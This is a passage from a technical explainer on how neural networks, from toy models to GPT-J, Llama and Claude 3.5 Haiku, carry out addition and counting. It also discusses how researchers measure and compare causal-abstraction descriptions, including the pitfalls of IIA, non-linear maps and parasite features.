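where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. It multiplies the coordinates for a and b to get the point for a + b, using the trigonometric identities that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in GPT-J. Each candidate answer c then gets the logit

Clock(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the right answer. Attention supplies the multiplication, because a head multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input.

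Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what would happen without it. They trained a network with constant attention weights, so that it could only add the two vectors before they reached the MLP. It still put the numbers on circles and still got every sum right. It did this by working with the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On the circle with period 10, the midpoint for 18 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.18). Like the sum of the two vectors, it lies at 216 degrees, while the right answer is at 72 degrees. Doubling 216 degrees gives one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the right angle for the answer. Doubling always works because the midpoint lies either in the direction of the average of the two angles or exactly opposite it, and doubling either direction gives the sum of the angles.

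A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 18 and 4, the new horizontal coordinate is 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.26 for the new vertical coordinate. The point (0.07, 0.26) lies at about 75 degrees, and the nearest mark is at 72 degrees. Neurons are well suited to this calculation because a pair of them can compute an absolute value, with one active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs.

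Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The logits are approximately

Pizza(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because pairs with different sums can have the same midpoint. On the circle with period 10, 8 is opposite 3 and 9 is opposite 4, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although 8 + 3 ends in 1 and 9 + 4 ends in 3. Networks compensate by using several circles on which different numbers are opposite each other. For p = 59, the network with constant attention answered 32.8% of sums correctly when the researchers left it only one circle and 91.4% when they left it three.

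The same factor can be used to tell the two methods apart by their outputs. When only one circle was left in place, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's logit hardly depended on the distance between a and b, as the Clock predicts. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention across many training runs, they saw a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other, with what may be hybrids in between.

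In these experiments, only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers had circular number vectors, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

The Clock and Pizza methods both produce the angle for a + b, so a high-level description that records only angles fits both. They differ in how they compute the angle and in the length of the resulting vector. Under the Pizza formula, the vector for 18 + 4 on this circle is less than a third as long as the vector for 8 + 8, whereas the Clock gives both the same length. The helix for a + b in GPT-J is compatible with either method.

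### Neurons that fire on evenly spaced numbers

Clock and Pizza might be two versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues this using the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. It must be 3, 10, 17 and so on, up to 87. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, up to 88. Each remainder is a simple rule that allows many numbers, but only 10 satisfies both.

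Neurons in these networks respond to waves, and some waves are remainder rules. With a modulus of 66, a neuron might respond to a with

cos(2π · 11a / 66),

which repeats every six numbers. It is 1 at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, 0.5 right next to them, and negative further away. If the modulus is 67, a neuron with the same frequency responds with cos(2π · 11a / 67), and the pattern no longer repeats exactly because 11 does not divide 67. The response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and only 0.59 at 60. It is still strongest on numbers spaced six apart, but it fades with every step.

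Mathematicians call the set of all numbers with the same remainder a coset. McCracken and colleagues call the fading version an approximate coset, meaning the numbers within some number of equal steps of a centre. In their account, a first-layer neuron responds most strongly when a and b both lie near the centres of such sets, and it then supports a set of answers that includes the right one. The network uses a few frequencies, with neurons at different centres for each, and the right answer is the number that all of them support.

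These sets are large. In the example with 67, the response is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, so a single neuron narrows the field only by about half. McCracken and colleagues therefore calculated how many frequencies a network needs. With m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than a fraction δ of its own value, with probability at least ρ, if

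m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a gap of a tenth and a probability of one half, four frequencies are enough for n = 59, and six are enough for n = 590. The number of frequencies in the trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

The researchers tested their description on networks with one to four layers, including both Clock and Pizza transformers. They fitted waves to the neurons and replaced the real values with the fitted ones. Networks without attention kept perfect accuracy when every neuron followed a simple sum of waves in a and b. Transformers needed extra terms in a + b after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, which suggests that the resemblance to the Chinese remainder theorem is more than superficial.

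This strongly supports the description of single neurons, but it is weaker support for the claim that the networks all use one algorithm, because McCracken and colleagues reach that claim by deliberately leaving out how the weights compute each activation. They compare the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, but Clock and Pizza differ in exactly the details the template leaves out, including how they behave on opposite numbers. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description should preserve.

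### How the votes add up

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained why the sum of so many imprecise neurons comes out right in networks with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. During training, the frequencies within each neuron compete until only one remains, usually the one that started out strongest and best aligned. The neuron's input weight for the number j then follows cos(ωj + φ) and its output weight follows cos(ωj + 2φ), where ω depends on the frequency and φ is a phase that shifts the wave.

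If such a neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of candidate j is proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + j) + 4φ)].

Inside the brackets, the term cos(ω(a + b − j)) peaks at the right answer and is the same for every neuron with this frequency. The rest is noise that depends on the neuron's phase, so a single neuron can favour a wrong answer. With three neurons at phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the noise would cancel exactly and leave only the common term. In the trained networks the phases were spread almost evenly, so nearly all the noise cancelled.

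He and colleagues prove that the total has a simple form when all eleven frequencies are equally represented. For 18 + 4, up to a common scale factor, 22 scores 10.5 and most other answers score −1. Two false peaks remain, one at twice each input, 8 (2 × 4) and 13 (2 × 18 = 36, modulo 23), but at 4.75 they are too low to change the answer. They come from the factor with a − b, which also causes trouble for the Pizza.

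The analysis used squaring to make the mathematics easier, but the networks used ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. To check that this difference was harmless, the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained networks with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers and absolute values, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with cubes or no nonlinear function. The phases cancel out the part of ReLU that passes its input through, and what remains behaves like an absolute value.

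This is the most complete case of rule-like neurons adding on circles. He and colleagues derive the joint result from the formulas for the parts, under conditions that the trained networks approximately met. The case is also tiny, with only 529 possible sums. Most of the experiments used all of them for training, although networks trained on three quarters of the sums eventually solved the rest too.

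Neurons within a layer can also be unordered and still carry out an algorithm. All of these neurons are in one layer, and the network adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. Each neuron's output is biased on its own. This fits the definition of a bag of heuristics, yet the bag is a general method for every pair of numbers because the neurons' phases are balanced. No list of single-neuron rules would show that balance. Order can still matter between the layers of a language model.

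### Ranges, last digits and a curve

The small networks provide no evidence about range rules, which are harder to translate into waves than remainder rules. Two Anthropic studies describe parts of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to ranges. These parts are features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, so each may be spread over many neurons.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths for adding 36 + 59. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that fires when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Together the two paths single out 95.

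The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in an addition table, and the account as a whole resembles the bag of heuristics. The account would also fit a network that has a circle with period 10 and a coarser representation of size. Deciding between the two would require knowing whether the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sums end in 5 all write the same position on the circle, and whether later layers read that position. Without that evidence, the study only suggests that table-like features could implement addition on a circle.

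The evidence goes further in the companion case, which is about counting. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the same model decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the usual width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

The network has ten features for the number of characters so far in the line, each active over a range. For example, one fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Examined one by one, they look like ten range rules, but for most counts two neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strength changes smoothly as the line gets longer.

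The researchers then averaged the model's internal state at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When they rebuilt the states from the ten features alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks where each feature is centred. The ten rules and the position on the curve are therefore two ways to record the same quantity, up to a small error.

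A linear probe also predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985, much as a line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly. The curve has the advantage that the model can rotate it. An attention head compares the current count with the line width by rotating the count's curve along the width's curve, so that the two match when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues could read this rotation directly from the head's weights. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different shifts can together.

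Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions seriously damaged the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the model's count with that of a shorter or longer line, in those six dimensions alone, changed whether it predicted a break.

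The way the model builds the curve also follows the pattern of the addition neurons. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the early counting. Each writes roughly along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved.

For line counting, Gurnee and colleagues established that range-like features realise a position in a continuous space. They call the two descriptions dual, and say that a list of features imposes a "complexity tax" when a simpler geometric account exists. They report that tools with different numbers of features found very similar ranges for the count, with some splitting, which is some evidence that such lists don't depend mainly on the researcher's settings.

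The range neurons in Llama could be pieces of a similar curve for the size of a sum. That would remove much of the remaining difficulty with range rules, but it is a conjecture, since counting characters is a different task from addition and features are different units from neurons.

The simpler account leaves out things that matter in practice. The shape of the curve would not have suggested testing "@@", a marker in records of code changes, but Gurnee and colleagues found that some counting heads attend to it when they looked at what else the heads respond to. When they inserted the marker into the "aluminum" prompt, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a break.

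*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats part of the experiment on openly available models and again finds features that rise and fall over a range of positions. An automatic tool gave these features short labels, which often missed what the features do in the counting.

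## Approximate abstraction: how much mismatch is allowed

An exact abstraction must match the network under every permitted intervention, so one failed swap refutes it. No description of how GPT-J or Llama does ordinary addition meets that standard. Swapping the subspace that holds the sum in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best results so far, produces the predicted answer only 96.6% of the time. Researchers therefore have to decide how much error a description can have and still count as correct, and their choice of measure can determine which of two descriptions looks better.

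### Measuring how far off a description is

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, treat small mismatches as the normal case in science. Real gases don't follow the ideal gas law exactly, for example, but the law still helps people understand and control them. In the approximate theory, intervening and then translating no longer has to give exactly the same result as translating first. The error of an intervention i is the distance d between the two results:

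error(i) = d(τ(state of the network after i), state of the high-level model after ω(i)).

If this error is at most α for every permitted intervention and every input, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. The abstraction is exact when α is 0.

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d open because it depends on what someone wants to predict. For example, GPT-J's most common mistake is an answer that is 10 too low. Suppose a description predicts 22 and the network answers 12. If d only records whether the two numbers are equal, the error is the same size as if the network had answered 21. If d is the difference between the numbers, the error is ten times as large as it would be for 21. If d compares only the last digits, there is no error.

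In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) object that choosing d means deciding how much each high-level variable matters, when those variables are part of the description being tested. They add that someone who knows what task the description is for can simply test it on that task.

Researchers also have to combine the errors from many tests into one figure. Here are two invented descriptions, each with 100 tests:

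| Measure | Off by 1 on every test | Right on 99 tests, off by 50 on one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst error | 1 | 50 |
| Average error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tests with an error of 10 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Tests with exactly the right answer | 0% | 99% |

The first description has the smaller worst-case error, but the second has the smaller average error. When some inputs are more likely than others, Beckers and colleagues average the error over inputs but still use the intervention with the largest error. IIA averages over both inputs and interventions and counts only exact matches, so a rare failure hardly lowers it, however large the error is.

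Judging by the worst case can also be too strict, because one high-level intervention often has many low-level versions. One could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore let researchers weight the versions by how likely they are. The same problem arises with circles, since many combinations of neuron activations put a sum at the mark for 22, and most never occur on real prompts. If the circles predict the network's answer after realistic changes but not after bizarre ones, the weights determine how much those failures count against the circles.

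### Errors in a chain

Each step in the chain from the network to neuron functions, circle positions and the sum can add an error. Beckers and colleagues bound the total error in two simple cases. If the first step is an exact abstraction and the second simplifies the high-level model with an error of α, the total error is at most α. If the first step instead simplifies the network with an error of α and the second abstracts exactly from the simplified version, the total error is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation to the high-level model multiplies a difference between the network's state and the simplified one. The second case applies when fitted formulas replace the real neurons, and circle positions then summarise the formulas.

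Suppose the fitted formulas shift the sum's position by 10 degrees on every circle. On the circle with period 10, the marks are 36 degrees apart, so the nearest mark is still the correct one. On the circle with period 100, the marks are 3.6 degrees apart, so the nearest mark gives a number that is off by 3. The size of the error in the neurons is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the error in the sum.

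With some error measures, two simplifications that each have a small error can combine into one with a large error. Rischel and Weichwald start from a model of a room with two air conditioners and simplify it twice, each time removing one machine's influence on the temperature. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both machines at their top setting, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, while the final model gives this a very low probability. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when both steps have tiny errors. They propose a different measure, for which the total never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. With that measure,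 the steps in this example have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proves that the total error over several steps is at most the sum of the errors at each step. The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it does not carry over to KL divergence in general. When every model gives one definite answer, the average total variation distance is the share of tests on which the answers differ. If the answers differ on 5% of tests at each of three steps, the total mismatch is therefore at most 15%, provided that the tests at the different levels correspond. Nobody can yet calculate this total for addition, because the formulas for single neurons describe GPT-J, while the best evidence that neurons jointly write to circles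 comes from Llama 3.1 8B.

Testing a description one link at a time leaves a similar gap. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a description is perfect about the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z. The measurements for the two links come from separate interventions and don't capture how the links are related. So even if researchers knew exactly how two numbers determine the sum's position and how that position determines the logits, they would still have to test the whole path from the numbers to the logits.

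### Why nobody can rank the two studies' scores

Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition in Llama 3 8B has a faithfulness of 0.97, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect in GPT-J. The 0.97 means that certain attention heads and MLP layers are enough for addition when averages replace everything else. Both groups accept roughly this circuit, and its score would be the same if the MLP layers added by rotation, so the higher number is not evidence that the bag of heuristics is the more accurate account.

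The measures differ too:

| Score | What the researchers replaced | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 (Llama 3 8B) | Everything outside the circuit, with averages | The correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, rescaled |
| 86% (GPT-J) | The vector at the first number, with the helix | The rise in the correct answer's logit, compared with the rise from the real vector |
| About 75% (GPT-J) | The important neurons' inputs, with fitted formulas | How much of these neurons' contribution to performance remained |

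Such measures can diverge widely even with the same baseline. In an invented sum whose correct answer is 22, the intact network gives 22 a logit of 20, its highest. When averages replace the important components, 22 gets 10 and the best wrong answer gets 16. When a proposed description replaces them instead, 22 gets 19 and the best wrong answer gets 19.5. Dividing 22's logit by the highest logit gives 0.974 for the description and 0.625 for the averages, so the description's rescaled score is 0.93. The description also recovers 90% of the logit that 22 lost. But the network now gives the wrong answer, so its accuracy on this sum is zero.

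*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of claim that researchers support with such figures. A fidelity claim is that a simpler model behaves like the network under matching interventions, and IIA measures this. A recovery claim is that a part of the network supports a behaviour, because much of the behaviour returns when researchers restore that part. Ordinary activation patching measures recovery, and a circuit's score can support either kind of claim.

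Different sets of components can have similarly high recovery scores. Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, an older language model, on completing sentences with the right person's name. A circuit of three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, and a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%.

Scores on a single measure also depend heavily on the interventions. Another of Asiaee's experiments compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The original and compressed networks agreed 99.0% of the time when about a tenth of the kept neurons were swapped between images, but only 68.9% of the time when about half were. With only 128 neurons kept, one compression method scored 95.6% and another 91.7% on the smaller swaps. On the larger swaps they scored 48.3% and 49.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

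### Two descriptions that are each 90% right

Suppose two descriptions each predict a network's output correctly on 90% of the same 1,000 tests. Each fails on 100 tests, so at least one fails on at most 200. Both match the network, and therefore each other, on the remaining 800 or more. In general, if the descriptions are correct on fractions p and q of the tests, they must agree on at least a fraction p + q − 1, so two descriptions that are each correct on 60% are guaranteed to agree on only 20%.

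The actual agreement may be higher. If both descriptions make the same wrong predictions on the same 100 tests, they agree on all 1,000. If their failures fall on different tests, they disagree on 200. If researchers used different tests for each description, two scores of 90% don't guarantee any minimum level of agreement between the descriptions.

The tests on which two descriptions disagree may be the most important ones. Suppose a network follows the Pizza formula, has only the circle with period 10, and outputs the last digit of a sum. When the last digits of the two numbers differ by 5, as in 18 + 3, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and all ten digits get the same score. This happens for 10% of pairs of numbers below 100. On the other 90%, the network gives the right digit, as the Clock would. If researchers tested the Clock as a description of this network on random sums,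 it would score about 90%, and its failures would all be on the sums that distinguish the two algorithms.

Random tests may miss rarer failures. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* shows that if a wrong description fails on a fraction p of inputs, the number of tests needed to detect this grows in proportion to 1/p, whatever the size of the network. If a description fails on 1% of sums, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

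### Different descriptions for different inputs

A description with a middling score may fit some inputs perfectly and others not at all. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore assigns different inputs to different high-level models.

They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X + Y + Z, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Using distributed alignment search, they found that the network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and had only the complete sum at layer 11. For the layers in between, a model that adds X and Y first fitted better than one that starts with X + Z or Y + Z, probably because GPT-2 has no access to Z when it processes Y. Even the better model did not fit every input.

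At layer 7, Pîslar and colleagues combined several models. For some inputs, the combined model might describe the network as having already computed X + Y, and for others as still holding Y by itself. Inputs that fit neither description are assigned to a trivial model, whose only internal variable is the final answer. The trivial model is always right but explains nothing. The researchers call the share of inputs assigned to the other models the strength of the hypothesis, and they measure faithfulness with IIA.

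To form the groups, they swapped internal states between every pair of inputs in both directions. For each high-level model, a program ranked the inputs by how well their swaps worked and added them to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stayed above a chosen threshold. The program assigned the largest group to its model, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs. At thresholds from 90% to 100%, combined models explained more of the 1,000 inputs than their parts did alone, but at 80% they had no advantage.

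The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 100%, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. One combination of models covered 75%, or 48 inputs, and another covered 88%. In the first combination, the network has already applied the operator in front of X for some inputs and still holds it separately for others. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80%, every single model covered all 64 inputs, so combining models is only necessary when few errors are allowed.

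These figures are probably optimistic. The program forms the groups from the same swaps it uses to score them, and it would find some group without failures even if the failures were scattered at random. The score also covers only swaps within a group. If the 48 inputs were split evenly between two models, the score would leave out about half of the possible swaps.

A network could also rotate for some sums and use other rules for the rest. In GPT-J, 100 is an obvious candidate for the boundary, because the line in its number vectors breaks there. If GPT-J rotates only when both numbers are below 100, rotation could describe every sum that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied but only a small share of those in Nikankin and colleagues' range. Both groups could then be largely right about their own sums. Researchers could test this by fixing the boundary in advance and running new swaps, including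 some across it. If sums on both sides use the same circles, a position copied from one side should also work on the other.

This approach assigns each input to one model, so it has trouble describing a network that uses both methods on the same sum. Llama 3.1 8B may be such a network, because it can still do some addition without its 28 addition neurons. Describing a network like this would take a model that adds up the contributions of both methods. The groups in GPT-2 may not reflect different methods, since at the same layer the network could be further along in the same computation for some inputs than for others.

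### Which scores deserve trust

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* compares more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions are already known. The systems include a gas, a computer processor and a transformer built to run a known program. For each system, the paper also includes deliberately wrong descriptions. Measures based on interventions were the best at distinguishing correct descriptions from wrong ones, though some did better than others. In six further experiments on small models, each using a subtly faulty description, IIA detected the fault in only two.

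In one case that IIA missed, the low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the faulty description has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Swapping m between two runs changes z in the same way in both, and IIA depends only on the output, so it doesn't detect the error in m. Similarly, a high IIA for addition can show that a subspace functions as a sum without showing how the subspace encodes it.

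IIA also missed a hidden backup path. According to the description, the output depends only on M, but the output also becomes true whenever exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is true. Both are normally false, and IIA leaves them unchanged because it swaps only the variables in the description. Replacing a and b with their usual values would not reveal the path either. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit test could likewise miss such a path, because it holds everything outside the circuit at its average.

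The researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six faults. It averages the mismatch over interventions on one or more variables, compares intermediate values as well as outputs, and adds random disturbances to the variables that the description leaves out. In most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong description. However, only two of the ten systems had any left-out variables to disturb. In all ten, each high-level variable has its own separate low-level variables, so they are easier cases than a subspace spread over many shared neurons. The measure also takes the alignment map as given, so a description can still pass by using a contrived map.

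Asiaee's work concerns how precisely a limited number of tests can measure a score. For any score between 0 and 1 and n independent random tests, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 14 percentage points for 100 tests and 6 points for 512. The formula is cautious because it ignores how much the scores vary. A method that takes the variation into account needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in many of Asiaee's comparisons. The formula also assumes that researchers choose the number of tests in advance. If they stop as soon as the result looks good, they need the wider margins that Asiaee derives for that case. None of these margins can show that the chosen score measures the right thing.

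To compare two descriptions, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and interventions and recording the difference each time, because this difference often varies much less than two separate estimates. For addition, that would mean choosing one network, combining both groups' interventions in a single set of tests, and writing down each description's predictions before running the tests. Even by the cautious formula, about 4,600 tests would determine each description's score to within two percentage points. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and each allows many interventions, so this comparison is feasible.

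## Why passing the test is not enough

Suppose researchers ran that comparison and both descriptions correctly predicted more than 95% of the outcomes. They could conclude that both are true only if false descriptions rarely score that well, and recent work has found several ways that false descriptions can.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. These procedures have different intermediate values. The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits.

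Researchers deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the activations and were consistent with one another. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

So many readings are possible because the same activations can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count anything above 0.25 as "true", but it computes "and" if we count only values above 0.75. Either reading can pass the test if the later gates can be interpreted in a way that fits it.

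The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Excluding mappings that were part of a larger one, they found 159 with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. So a perfect score didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

When the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they use the same neurons for many tasks. Addition is also a harder test for a wrong description to pass than XOR, which has only four combinations of inputs. But GPT-J has far more neurons that could match a description by coincidence.

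Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. Explanations at different levels of abstraction simplify the network differently, so the definition doesn't cover them. It might not cover the bag of heuristics and the rotation either, because the heuristics keep individual neurons while the rotation keeps positions in a subspace.

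This doesn't make them compatible, because the claim that the rules are unordered still conflicts with the rotation. Each account also has rivals at its own level. A smooth circle with period 100 and a separate circle for the tens digit are both geometric descriptions of the same number vectors, and Clock and Pizza are both procedures for combining positions on circles. The definition applies fully to both pairs.

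### A map that can match anything

Méloux and colleagues limited their maps to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, as far as swaps between real inputs can show. The proof makes five assumptions:

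- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The researchers prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second one if we ignore rounding.

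To see how the proof works, suppose a network has memorised every sum of two numbers below 100, and we want to show that it does column addition, with a variable for the carry. The map turns each internal state into a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the whole state. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. If a number in the list identifies the state for 18 + 4, we can work out from it that the carry is 1.

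We copy the carry entry from 11 + 2 into the code for 18 + 4. Column addition with the carry set to 0 predicts 12. The new code mixes two sums, so no real input produces it, and we can choose which unused internal state it stands for. We pick one from which the network answers 12, perhaps one right beside the state for 10 + 2. The swap then has the predicted effect, and we can do the same for every other swap.

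The network still has no carry. We worked out the result of each swap by column addition and built those results into the map. We could use the same trick to "show" that the network adds by rotation, or that it converts both numbers to binary first.

Nobody could write such a map by hand for a language model, but Sutter and colleagues trained some for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and one of them gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

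The IIA reached 100% for models with random weights, at every size, when the map was a reversible neural network. These models can't do the task, so they don't even satisfy the theorem's last assumption. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until around step 3,000.

### The stone that adds

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches its states to the computation's steps. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this is too easy to satisfy. For instance, a stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If we call one of them "18 and 4", the next "carry 1" and the last "22", then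 by this standard the stone has added two numbers.

David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. This rules out the stone, which has no part we could change to make the answer 12. Causal abstraction makes a similar demand, and the map in the proof still passes its intervention tests. This makes the new argument stronger than the old ones.

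Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can reveal, because each map offers a way, at least in principle, to control the network's output. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Their use of "implement" is reasonable, but it makes the claim that GPT-J implements both accounts nearly uninformative on its own, since GPT-J would implement almost anything in this sense.

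### Simple maps can mislead too

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses rotations, which are too limited for the construction in the proof. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps also gave more sensible results than complicated ones, since their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of preferring linear maps but say they can't justify the preference formally. A network might also store some quantities in a way that no linear map can find.

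*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. This can happen when one direction in the network separates the inputs, an unrelated direction changes the output, and the map links the two. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

In an invented example, one coordinate is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate is normally 0, but pushing it above 0.5 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −0.5 lowers the answer by 10. So 27 + 64 is at (1, 0), and 18 + 11 is at (−1, 0).

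A researcher now tests whether the diagonal between these coordinates holds the carry. Moving 27 + 64 to the same position along the diagonal as 18 + 11 shifts it by (−1, −1), to (0, −1). The answer falls from 91 to 81, which is what column addition gives without the carry. The reverse swap raises 29 to 39, and a swap between two sums that both have a carry changes nothing. The diagonal passes every test even though the network never uses the carry.

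Something similar happened in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier researchers had failed to find a carry with rotations alone. *Parasite Features* added an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and swapping the supposed carry then changed the answer by 10, as predicted. But maps of this kind could also be trained to make the swap change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9. Each of these maps worked on at least 96.6% of the test sums. No sensible procedure for addition has a carry worth 3, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses a carry.

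Removing the two dimensions from Llama reduced its addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This result is not conclusive, because other components may have compensated, and Llama could still store a carry in some other form.

The paper also proves when a linear map can create a parasite feature. Take two perpendicular directions, one that separates the inputs into two classes and one that switches the output between two options. The map turns a difference along the separating direction into a movement along the other, multiplied by a factor λ. A suitable map exists if some λ satisfies

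(M + t) / 2d < λ < g / s.

Here d is the minimum distance of each class from zero along the separating direction, and s is the largest spread within a class. Along the output direction, t is the threshold for changing the output, M is the greatest distance of any state from zero, and g is the smallest gap between a state and the threshold. The left side makes λ large enough for swaps between classes to change the output, and the right side keeps λ small enough for swaps within a class to leave it unchanged. The condition is easiest to meet when the classes are compact and far apart, as they often are in trained networks. Rotations can also create parasite features, under stricter conditions.

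### What else to ask of a description

Testing on new cases helps against the most complicated maps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even their complicated maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the complicated maps still worked perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

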